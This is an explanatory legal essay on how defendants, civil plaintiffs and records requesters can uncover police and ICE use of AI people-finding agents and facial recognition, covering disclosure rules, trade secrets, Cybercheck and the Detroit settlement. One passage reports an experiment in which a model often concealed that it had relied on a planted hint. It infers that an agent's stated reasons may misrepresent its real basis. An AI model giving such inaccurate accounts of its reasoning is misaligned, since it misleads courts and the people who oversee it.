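Limits on an AI agent's searches protect people only if someone finds out when officers violate those limits. A criminal defendant is more likely to find out than most outsiders, because prosecutors must disclose some of what the police know.

Suppose that in the search for Daniel Reyes, Toledo's police instead have a warrant to arrest the Toledo man for burglary. A detective enters his name into the same AI agent, which returns 212 Birch Road with a score of 94. On Saturday officers enter the house, arrest the Columbus man, who is staying with his sister, and find illegal pills in his bag. Prosecutors soon realise that he is not the burglar, so they drop the burglary charge and prosecute him for the pills.

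The address may determine whether a jury hears about the pills, though it has no bearing on whose they were. Under *Payton v. New York* (1980), an arrest warrant lets officers enter the suspect's own home if they have reason to believe the suspect is inside. Under *Steagald v. United States* (1981), they normally need a separate search warrant to look for the suspect in someone else's home. Because the agent labelled Birch Road as Reyes's current home, the officers went in without seeking a search warrant for that house. The defence could ask the court to exclude the pills, but first it would have to learn where the address came from.

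### What prosecutors must hand over

The constitutional minimum comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. The duty covers evidence known only to the police, so prosecutors cannot avoid it by failing to ask.

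While the burglary charge stood, the agent's log would clearly have been Brady material, because it contained a birth date that was not the defendant's. After prosecutors replaced that charge with one over the pills, the log became much harder for the defense to obtain. It has no bearing on who owned the pills, and courts disagree about whether Brady covers information that would only help to exclude evidence.

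In federal cases, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure adds a wider duty. If the defendant asks, the government must share documents and data in its "possession, custody, or control" that are material to preparing the defence or that it plans to use in its main case at trial. The rule exempts most internal reports that officers write during an investigation. In 1996 the Supreme Court interpreted "defense" to mean only an answer to the charge itself, and some judges have concluded that Rule 16 does not cover material for challenging a search. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed in 2016.

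State courts handle most prosecutions, and some states require much more disclosure. New Jersey gives defendants broad, automatic access to the prosecution's file. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) writes that disclosure there depends mainly on whether the material is relevant, and that a judge can order more if a fair trial requires it. In Texas, the duty to disclose also covers evidence held by "any person under contract with the state", which could include the company that runs an agent.

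Disclosure under these duties often comes too late to help the defendant. Most defendants plead guilty, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose evidence that undermines their witnesses' credibility before a plea. The Columbus man might have to decide whether to accept a plea deal before anyone told him about the agent.

### Trade secrets and police secrets

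Even when information is relevant, a vendor may object that it is a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court mostly accepted this objection in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him a high risk. The vendor would not reveal how the program weighted its inputs.

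The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information that went into the score and because the score had not determined the sentence. It required later reports to include a warning to judges that the method was secret and that the program predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. This reasoning works poorly for an agent because it gathers its own inputs, which the Columbus man could not check without the log.

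New Jersey's appeals court was much more willing to order disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Corey Pickett faced a murder charge, and prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates whether a mixture of DNA includes a particular person's. The developer wanted to keep tight control over its roughly 170,000 lines of source code. The court ordered access for the defence. Fasciale summarises the test as two steps:

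1. The side that wants secrecy shows good cause for it.
2. The defendant then shows a "particularized need" for the information. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including any support from an expert, how specific it is, how the court could protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

A court can issue a protective order that lets named experts examine the code without making it public. The experts can be required to work in a locked room, and they face penalties for sharing the code. A judge can also look at the material privately, but is less likely than an expert to spot a programming error. In 2016 a defence expert gained access to New York City's own DNA program and found that it dropped some data from its calculations without its users' knowledge.

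Police also object that criminals could use the information to avoid detection. Courts let police protect informants' names and the positions of hidden surveillance equipment, but can override this privilege when the defence needs the information. The government can also drop the case to keep the information secret. In 2017 federal prosecutors dropped child pornography charges against Jay Michaud rather than reveal the code the FBI had used to identify his computer. Police could reasonably use the privilege to hide the locations of their cameras from a burglar, but it would be a poor reason to hide the fact that nobody had compared two birth dates.

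*State v. Andrews* (2016) is the older case most like an agent's search, because police used the technology only to find a suspect and it was never evidence of a crime. Baltimore police wanted Kerron Andrews for attempted murder. They used a Hailstorm, a device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, and traced him to someone else's house, where they also found a gun. The officers had a court order for a simpler kind of phone tracking and had not told the judge about the device. Prosecutors at first told the defence that they had no information about how police had found him.

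The police had signed an agreement with the FBI to keep the device secret, even from courts. Maryland's second-highest court held that the police had needed a warrant, upheld the exclusion of the gun, and condemned the agreement because it prevented judges from doing their job. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that the department had used such devices about 4,300 times since 2007. In many of those cases, the defendant probably never knew that a device had been used. Any agency that buys an AI agent should refuse contract terms that would stop the agency from describing the search to a court.

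Police can also hide a lead without any agreement. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips to officers and told them to conceal where the tips came from. The officers would find another reason to stop the suspect's car and present that as the start of the case, a practice called "parallel construction". Police could easily hide an AI agent's lead in the same way, because an officer who had watched Birch Road for a day could truthfully describe what was visible from the street without mentioning the lead.

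### Leads from facial recognition

Police usually describe a facial recognition match as a lead, so recent rulings on the technology are a good guide to how courts might treat an agent's answer.

In 2019 someone robbed a phone shop in New Jersey. Police identified Francisco Arteaga as their main suspect after facial recognition software matched grainy footage of the robber to his mugshot. They had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. He asked for thirteen items, including the source code, error rates, every edited copy of the photograph, and the full list of candidates. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision in an opinion by Mawla (2023).

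The ruling made New Jersey the leading state on disclosure to defendants but did little for Arteaga, who had spent years in jail awaiting trial and took a plea deal.

Three years later, New Jersey's Supreme Court considered a similar request in *Miles*. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant who had not seen it identified a man in video from two blocks away as "Fat Daddy". Police ran a picture from that man's Instagram page through facial recognition. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates. His sister and a former girlfriend later recognised him in footage recorded about ninety minutes before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

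Prosecutors argued that the software was merely an "investigatory tool", that they would not mention it at trial, and that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. All seven justices rejected these arguments for withholding the basic facts. The state must identify the tools it used and explain how it used them, because the defence could use that information to question the identifications, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. Fasciale adds that a fair trial will usually require at least this information.

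The justices were less willing to order disclosure of source code. They refused to treat Arteaga's thirteen items as a checklist for every case, and Miles's lawyer was unsure whether the code would help. Miles can ask again if he shows a particular need for it. Tamar Lerer, a public defender who argued in support of Miles, welcomed even this part of the ruling because it recognises that "commercial concerns must yield to constitutional rights" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

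The compromise is sensible, and the two sides disagreed less than the litigation suggests. The state's attorney general had conceded that it was prudent to disclose the image police searched and the matches that came back. For an agent, similar information would include the detective's instruction and the other people the agent found. But *Miles* binds only New Jersey's courts, and even there defendants can't obtain records that nobody kept. When prosecutors looked for records of the searches, the state police said they had none. The public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

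An Ohio murder case raises the separate question of what police must tell the judge who issues a warrant. In February 2024, a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man in the back. Six days later, detectives watching live video saw a man with a similar build, clothes and walk. They sent pictures of him to a fusion center, an office that shares intelligence between police forces. The center used Clearview AI's software, which searches photographs collected from the internet, and sent back the name of Qeyeon Tolbert.

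The detective's application for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat did not mention facial recognition. It said police had "received an identification" from the fusion center. The center's report had warned that its results were leads, that investigators must verify them, and that nobody should use them in a court filing. Officers found a gun in the flat. In January 2025 a judge excluded the evidence found in the search, and prosecutors said they could not win a murder conviction without it, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

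An appeals court reversed the decision that September because the judge had skipped some necessary steps. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, sent the case back with two tests to apply:

- Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), did the detective make a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and would the application still justify a search without it?
- Under an Ohio ruling from 2015, did the detective present an important inference as a fact? An inference is more likely to be important if it bears directly on the judge's decision and rests on a long or complicated chain of reasoning.

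By April 2026 the state was appealing again, and civil liberties groups were asking the court to keep the evidence out. Prosecutors have a reasonable argument that the detectives did not depend on the software alone, since they had watched the man go in and out of the building.

The *Franks* test would rarely help a defendant against an agent. A statement is reckless only if the officer seriously doubted that it was true, and a detective who trusts a score of 94 has no such doubts. The Ohio test on hidden inferences looks more useful because it does not depend on the officer's honesty. If the Toledo detective had applied for a warrant to search Birch Road and written only that Reyes lived there, the judge would have had no chance to question the link between the two men's records, which was directly relevant and far from obvious. But the detective would have had to know about the link to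 disclose it.

The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with other civil liberties groups, cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used facial recognition. The brief also counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests involving the technology. In a lawsuit over another such arrest, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

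### The Cybercheck cases

The closest precedent for a people-finding agent is Cybercheck, which a Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold to American police. According to marketing published by Police1, investigators could start with as little as a victim's name or the address of a crime scene. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that the company also claimed Cybercheck could work out where someone was, or had been years earlier, using only public information and more than 700 algorithms. It supposedly inferred the location from wireless networks that the person's "cyber profile" had interacted with. The profile combined names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers that the software attributed to one person.

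Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that no human was involved between an investigator entering a case and the system producing the finished report. It is unclear whether Cybercheck used a language model, but it followed much the same steps as the agent in the Reyes search, from piecing together an identity to giving a location and a score.

Agencies could pay as little as $309 per case. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use a report at trial.

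One case concerned the killing of a 20-month-old boy in Akron, Ohio, on 2 August 2020. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but phone data from Sprint and Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there with 93.13 per cent "accuracy". Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then noticed that the report was for 20 August, eighteen days after the shooting, apparently because someone at the police department had entered the wrong date. The company also produced a second report that was identical except for the date, with the same wireless devices, time of day and score.

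The company stood by both reports and replied that a person may well return to the same place with the same device. That is possible, but an identical visit at the same time of day with the same score is very unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the software repeated whatever date the police supplied.

Malarcik asked for the software and subpoenaed Mosher. He says that experts in a related case saw only a few hundred lines of code, which searched public websites, although Mosher had testified that the software had about a million. Mosher also testified that Cybercheck kept no record of where its data came from, how it connected them or how it calculated its scores. It discarded contradictory information about who owned an email address. He said that keeping everything would take too much storage and that a skilled investigator could reproduce the results. Experts whom Wired consulted disagreed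 that the results could be reproduced, because the logs that show when a phone contacted a particular router are not normally public.

Cybercheck's scores did not fit Mosher's account of the error rate. He testified that only one of about 2,900 location searches had turned out to be wrong. In a Texas case, Cybercheck reported a score of 97.25 per cent. If every search had scored that high, and the scores were the probability that a result was correct, about 80 of the 2,900 searches (2.75 per cent) should have been wrong. Either the scores measured something else or the errors were not counted properly.

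Police customers had noticed some of Cybercheck's errors. An email provider told Ohio's state investigators that an email address in one report had never existed. A Mississippi analyst called Cybercheck's information about a missing child "completely false". Police in Aurora, Colorado, found Cybercheck useful in two of five cases, though neither led to an arrest.

Prosecutors usually withdrew the reports when someone was about to examine them. In Mendoza's case, they did so two days before a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for trial. They later withdrew reports in three more murder cases. In Texas, prosecutors gave up halfway through the hearing, before the defence could question Mosher. They could no longer find the printer that had supposedly detected the defendant's phone. Mosher also claimed to have testified as an expert in two Canadian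 trials, but Canadian prosecutors said he had testified in neither. Prosecutors in Colorado dropped a child abuse case after the defence looked into this claim.

Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024, and a Texas jury convicted another defendant without the Cybercheck report. An Akron prosecutor defended Cybercheck by saying that detectives had found some of the same information themselves. But in Mendoza's case, police had given the software the suspect, the place and the date, so a result that matched their theory was very weak evidence for it.

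Juries heard Cybercheck evidence when the defence did not object. At Adarus Black's trial for the murder of an eighteen-year-old woman in Akron, Mosher testified that Cybercheck placed Black at the crossroads where she was shot. Black challenged this testimony only on appeal, where he had to show an obvious error that changed the verdict. In *State v. Black*, Flagg Lanzinger (2024) assumed without deciding that the testimony was improper, but upheld the conviction because of the other evidence. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver of the car involved, and he then evaded police for nineteen months.

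Other Ohio judges refused to admit Cybercheck reports unless the company let defendants see its source code. Prosecutors appealed, and in September 2024 an appeals court ruled, for reasons unrelated to whether the software worked, that the trial court had been wrong to exclude the reports. That autumn the county sheriff was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath. By then, seven years after police began using Cybercheck, no court had decided whether its method was reliable.

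Discovery worked well in these cases mainly because prosecutors wanted to show the reports to a jury, which gave defence lawyers a document to examine and a witness to question. Thirteen cases are a tiny share of 24,000 searches. If Akron's police had used Cybercheck only to decide whom to watch, Malarcik might never have seen the wrong date.

### What changes with an agent

The Columbus man's lawyer would have a harder job than Malarcik did, because officers might write in their report only that they "received information" about Birch Road, and the prosecutor might not know about the agent either. A simple remedy would be to require officers to state in every report whether software suggested the person or the address, as California already requires them to label reports written with AI.

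Even if the defence learns about the agent, the agent's log may be missing or held by a contractor. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the defence violates the Constitution only if police acted in bad faith. A company's routine monthly deletion of its logs would probably not count as bad faith. If the contractor still has the log, federal prosecutors may argue that it is outside the government's control. The defence can ask the court to subpoena the contractor, but federal courts have traditionally required defendants to specify what they want and show that it would be relevant and admissible, which is difficult for someone who has never seen an agent's log.

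If the contractor had kept the original data, an expert could rerun the search a hundred times under a protective order, since a single rerun would not settle what happened. If the agent joined the two men's records in sixty runs and kept them apart in forty, a judge would have good reason to doubt the figure of 94.

The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than the record of its searches and results. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. An agent might similarly write that it linked two records because their address histories were consistent, when it had relied mostly on the shared name. Lawyers should therefore rely on the recorded searches and results, and treat the written reasons with suspicion.

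Source code would matter less than it did for TrueAllele, a DNA program whose code sets out the calculation. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from the language model's billions of numerical parameters, and even an expert could not simply read these to find out why the agent confused two men. The agent's log is more useful and contains fewer commercial secrets.

The court might admit the pills as evidence even if the log were complete. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer wrongly showed an active warrant. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun they found because the error was isolated carelessness, but suggested that the result could differ if police had been reckless in maintaining the records. Toledo's police would argue that the agent's mistake was also isolated carelessness. To answer that, the defence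 would need to know how often the agent had been wrong before and whether the police knew.

### A request about Birch Road

A useful request would not depend on technical terms, since the lawyer may not know what kind of software the police used. The Columbus man's lawyer could ask for the following:

1. Explain how officers came to believe that Daniel Reyes lived at 212 Birch Road. Name every program, database and company that contributed to the answer.
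2. Provide the exact instruction that the detective gave the software, and any later ones.
3. Provide the full record of the search, including results that the software or the police did not use.
4. Identify every record that the software treated as belonging to the man in the warrant. Did anyone compare full dates of birth?
5. List the other people and addresses that came up.
6. Explain what the score of 94 measures. Provide any tests, complaints or records of wrong addresses.
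7. State what officers checked before they entered the house, and who checked it.
8. Provide any policy, contract or agreement that limits what police may reveal about the software.
9. Preserve the data and the version of the software so that an expert can repeat the search. If the company claims a trade secret, the defence will accept a protective order.

The fourth item would expose the error, but the lawyer would probably need the answer to the first to interest a judge. Under the reasoning in *Miles*, most of the list should be available without a special showing. Ohio's courts do not have to follow that ruling, and the police could fairly object to the sixth item if it made them search years of unrelated cases. A summary of known errors would be a reasonable compromise.

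### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony in federal court to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. Federal judges have considered a new rule, proposed Rule 707, that would apply the same standard when a party presents a machine's output without an expert. Otherwise, prosecutors could avoid questions about a program by not calling its designer to testify.

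The proposal has stalled. The committee that drafted it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, while the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought it was too broad. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent it back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the drafters planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026.

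Rule 707 might have forced an earlier decision on Cybercheck if a federal prosecutor had tried to present a report without Mosher's testimony. It probably would not cover the Reyes search, because the draft that Bexis (2025) reproduces applies to machine-generated evidence that a party has "offered", and prosecutors would offer the pills, not the address. Most of the evidence rules also do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant. Prosecutors could respond to a strict rule by using software only for leads, which would make the software's role harder to see.

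### Deportation cases

These duties apply only in criminal cases, and most people whom ICE's skip tracers look for will not be facing one. Deportation is a civil process, so the government does not have to provide a lawyer, Rule 16 and its state equivalents do not apply, and courts have generally not extended Brady to these hearings. The person has a right to examine the evidence the government presents, but that evidence concerns nationality and immigration status, so ICE does not need to present an address or explain how it got one.

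An immigration judge can issue a subpoena if the person shows that the evidence is essential. That would be difficult to show for an agent's log, which has no bearing on whether the person may stay in the country. The federal appeals court for the western states gives people a right to certain documents in their own immigration files, but those files would probably not include a log on a contractor's computer. Elsewhere, people usually have to file a public records request.

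Getting the log might not change the result either. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), which arose from immigration arrests at two workplaces, the Supreme Court held five to four that the exclusionary rule does not generally apply in deportation hearings. It added that an unlawful arrest does not prevent the government from bringing a person before a court.

The majority thought that excluding evidence would do little to deter unlawful arrests, since officers could often prove deportability in other ways and the agency had its own rules and training. It also worried about burdening a simple hearing system that handled a very large number of cases. Justice Byron White, in dissent, saw no good reason to expect less deterrence than in criminal cases. His argument is stronger now, because an AI agent can supply thousands of addresses a month and some of the internal oversight offices that might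 catch abuses have lost most of their staff. Delay is also still a concern, because immigration courts have enormous backlogs.

The Court left room for exceptions if officers' violations were egregious or became widespread, and several appeals courts have excluded evidence, or said they would, for egregious violations. An honest mistake about an address would seldom qualify, but repeatedly entering homes in reliance on software that ICE knew to be unreliable might. To prove that, a person would need the error records, which no one in a deportation case has a clear right to see.

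If prosecutors charge someone with the federal crime of returning after deportation, Brady and Rule 16 apply, and the defence could ask how officers found the defendant's house. But several appeals courts have held that a defendant cannot suppress proof of identity or the existing immigration file merely because the arrest was unlawful, and those are often all the evidence prosecutors need.

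## Civil lawsuits and public records requests

Someone who never faces a criminal charge can still file a civil lawsuit. The woman at 212 Birch Road, for example, could sue over the officers' visit even though they arrested nobody there. Journalists and campaign groups can also request an agency's records and go to court if the agency refuses.

In a criminal case, questions about the software usually stop once prosecutors drop the charge or offer a plea deal, but a civil plaintiff can keep asking. In federal court, each side can demand any unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. The plaintiff can question officials under oath before trial, make a city prepare a witness to speak on its behalf, and subpoena a vendor that is not part of the case. A judge can award damages or issue an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something.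 The two sides can also settle the case by agreeing to new rules that the court enforces for years.

In a lawsuit about an AI agent, a lawyer could use discovery to get the contractor's log and to ask an ICE manager under oath how many other addresses had been wrong.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams. Detroit police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. The contractor picked Williams. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a detective left these weaknesses out of the warrant application. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of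 his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

Williams learned about the software, an advantage that most people wrongly located by an agent would lack. Officers later admitted the computer had made a mistake, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

Williams sued the detective for misleading the judge who issued the warrant, and the city for having no policy on facial recognition and failing to train its officers. To win damages from a city under the main federal civil rights statute, a plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or serious failure to train caused the violation; it is not enough that the city employs an officer who broke the law. Detroit used this rule as a defence in a motion in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, a suit by Michael Oliver, another man its police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. According to Kamani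 (2026), the city withdrew the motion in March 2024 and settled for $110,000.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Williams v. City of Detroit* shows two years of disputes over discovery. A judge ordered the city to produce more material in June 2022. A year later, Williams's lawyers asked for sanctions, partly because the city had sent an unprepared witness. Williams also had to give up some privacy because the city persuaded the judge to order him to undergo a mental examination.

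In return, his lawyers obtained testimony from six city representatives, the city's 2017 solicitations to vendors, and an internal memorandum about the false arrest. The ACLU put much of this material online, where other plaintiffs can use it.

The case ended in June 2024 with a payment of $300,000, as Fortune (2024) reported, and a settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Its main terms are:

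- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant because of a facial recognition lead alone, or a lead combined with a line-up. They need further independent and reliable evidence.
- They also need independent evidence before they put the person in a line-up.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each lead. Two commanders must approve any resulting arrest in writing.
- A report on each lead describes the picture's flaws, any edits, and how many other photos of the same person the database holds. Police must attach it to warrant requests and give it to prosecutors if they file charges.
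- The police must audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.
- The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not propose weaker rules before then.

The rule on line-ups corrects a weakness in the city's earlier policy. Detroit had banned arrests based solely on a facial recognition match since 2019, but its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) says that in each known case, police showed a witness the face that the software returned. The software returns people who look like the culprit, so a witness may easily choose the same person.

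In the Reyes search, a Saturday visit to Birch Road would give similarly false confirmation. An equivalent rule for agents would require evidence connecting the man in ICE's file to the house without relying on the agent's link between the two records. A lease with his full birth date would be enough.

Detroit's police have used facial recognition much less since then. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. The police attribute the decline to the rules that followed the settlement. Some of it may have started earlier, because the police chief announced stricter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. Williams's case was also pending then, so litigation probably contributed to the decline either way.

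It is harder to tell whether the police obey the rules. By the department's own count, the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that broke the policy up to 21 December 2025, and the *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists none in the first three months of 2026. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit of old cases, but it did not immediately supply the findings. It also said it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest.

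Detroit must keep its audit trail for at least one year, but that minimum would be too short for an AI agent's log. Williams sued fifteen months after his arrest. If a contractor deleted the log after a year, a plaintiff who took as long as Williams to sue would have no log to request.

The settlement binds only Detroit, and people elsewhere are still bringing similar cases. In September 2026 a grandmother who had spent six months in jail after a facial recognition error sued police for $10 million, according to The Korea Daily's *AI facial recognition* (2026).

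### Bridges and the duty to test for bias

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won a case against South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He won without showing that the software had made a mistake about him. The force's cameras probably scanned him in a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The system deleted unmatched faces almost at once, so no record could prove that he had been scanned, but the police did not dispute that he could sue.

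In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force's facial recognition pilot was unlawful for three reasons. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also breached its equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. Tomlinson (2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

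The manufacturer had refused to share details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty to check for bias. Similarly, if a British force bought a people-finding agent and the vendor would not explain how it matches names, the force would need to test for itself whether the agent confuses people from some ethnic groups more often than others.

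Bridges received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. The court also thought the intrusion on him had been proportionate, so the police could resume using live facial recognition once they had fixed the other problems. They did, and they now use it more widely than before. The lawsuit also led to national guidance on the technology, which the College of Policing published in 2022, and to a National Physical Laboratory study, published in 2023, that tested the South Wales software for bias.

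### Requesting records

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records without showing an injury. The agency normally has twenty working days to decide whether to comply, and the requester can sue if it misses the deadline or withholds too much. States have similar laws that cover their police.

Two exemptions matter most for policing software. One protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and the other protects law enforcement techniques if releasing them could help people break the law without getting caught. ICE could reasonably withhold a list of the databases an agent searches, because some people would try to keep their names out of them. It would have a much weaker argument for withholding the agent's error rate, because knowing it would hardly help a fugitive hide.

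In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, asked the NYPD for records on predictive policing. The NYPD refused most of the request, partly to protect vendors' secrets and its own methods, and the Brennan Center sued. The New York Supreme Court (2017), a trial court despite its name, described the public records law as "duly weighted in favor of disclosure". To address the security concern, the judge let the NYPD withhold the most recent six months of the software's output but ordered it to release the rest. The NYPD also had to release its emails with vendors, after removing phone numbers and social security numbers.

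The same approach would suit AI agents. An agency could release statistics on an agent's searches, or logs without people's names, some months after closing the cases.

The NYPD tested three commercial predictive policing products and then built its own. The Intercept (2018) reported that no privacy or use policy governed the department's predictive policing. When the Brennan Center asked for one, the NYPD supplied a nine-year-old policy for its camera network. New York's POST Act later required the kind of policy the NYPD had lacked.

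According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the NYPD started to release documents in November 2018, eleven months after the judge's order, and finished in April 2019, almost three years after the request. After such a delay, records about an agent might describe a version no longer in use. In a second case, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) asked a court to make the NYPD remove improper redactions.

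Federal cases can take even longer. *DC Judge Orders ICE To Disclose Metadata In FOIA Fight* (Setty, 2025) describes a dispute of more than ten years over metadata from two ICE databases. In December 2025, the judge ruled that ICE had wrongly withheld the metadata under the exemption for law enforcement techniques. TRAC, a research organisation that collects immigration records, won another ruling in March against ICE and CBP (TRAC, 2026). A judge rejected all the government's arguments and ordered the agencies to start releasing case-by-case enforcement data.

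Requesters may be unable to get an agent's logs through FOIA. The law covers an agency's own records and those that a contractor stores on its behalf for records management, so logs that a skip tracer keeps for its own purposes are probably not covered. The Supreme Court also held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that data held by a private research group were not agency records, even though the agency had a right to obtain them. A contract that lets ICE request the logs would therefore not make them subject to FOIA until ICE collected them.

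A requester might do better to ask for payment records. ICE pays its skip-tracing contractors bonuses for speed and accuracy, so it should have invoices and some record of which addresses it accepted. If those records show how many it rejected, they could provide the first estimate of an error rate, without anyone having to see how the agents work.

### What lawsuits have revealed about ICE

The testimony about ELITE came from a case challenging ICE's practice of making arrests without warrants. A woman identified in court as M-J-M-A was in a van on her way to work in Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025 when officers smashed a window and pulled her out. They detained about 35 people that day, according to IBTimes UK. Her lawyers questioned the officers under oath as part of the case.

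One officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps" for people with an "immigration nexus". Another said that a nexus could mean any past contact with immigration officials. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* also quotes testimony about a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. DHS's public inventory contains none of this. The order is especially useful to know about because officers with a daily target have less reason to spend an hour checking an address.

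On 27 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. He found that ICE had probably broken the law by arresting people without properly considering whether they were likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. Biometric Update reported that he described officers as "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. The injunction limits arrests but leaves ICE free to use ELITE. Officers could still go to a wrong address because of the app without violating the injunction, as long as they followed the rules on arrests.

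Several lawsuits challenge Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that ICE used before finishing the required safeguards. According to Biometric Update, Illinois alleges that officers have used the app in the field more than 100,000 times and that DHS keeps the data, including data from US citizens, for fifteen years. In Maine, people who watch and record immigration officers have brought a class action alleging that agents used such tools to identify them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is seeking ICE's documents in a public records case, which it describes in *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*.

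Records lawsuits have also produced the best public data on ICE's arrests. The Deportation Data Project's *ICE Data Update* announced the release of records from September 2023 to early June 2025, which a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, obtained by suing ICE. The spreadsheets have a row for each encounter, arrest, detention and removal. Codes replace people's names, so researchers can follow a case without knowing the person's name. According to the Pulitzer Center, researchers found that arrests in the community, rather than transfers from jails, had risen more than elevenfold since the month before President Trump's inauguration.

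Other courts have used the data. A Maryland judge cited an expert's analysis of it in a case about an overcrowded holding facility. The project still has trouble getting updates. In September 2025, David Hausman, one of its founders, requested fourteen years of records from ICE, and he sued when ICE did not supply them. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order re Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Hausman would probably succeed in showing that ICE had wrongly withheld the records. But the judge refused to order their quick release because Hausman had not identified an imminent event after which the data would lose its value.

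These spreadsheets could not reveal an AI agent's mistakes, because the order describes no rows for visits where officers found nobody and no field for the source of an address. Requesters could next ask for both. Arrest forms might also help, because they include a written account of the arrest, which may sometimes mention how officers found the person. The Guardian sued ICE and obtained data from nearly 140,000 of these forms, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

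### Standing

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs "standing", which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People who only suspect secret surveillance usually fail this test. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists lacked standing because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls, even though only the government knew whether it was.

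A second case is closer to the Reyes search. The credit bureau TransUnion compared its customers' first and last names, but not their birth dates, with a list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 people could sue because the company had sent the false alerts to businesses. Another 6,332 could not claim damages over the alerts because the company had kept them in its own files. By this reasoning, a false link that stays in a contractor's system gives nobody a right to sue, but the Columbus man has a better argument once the contractor reports the address to ICE.

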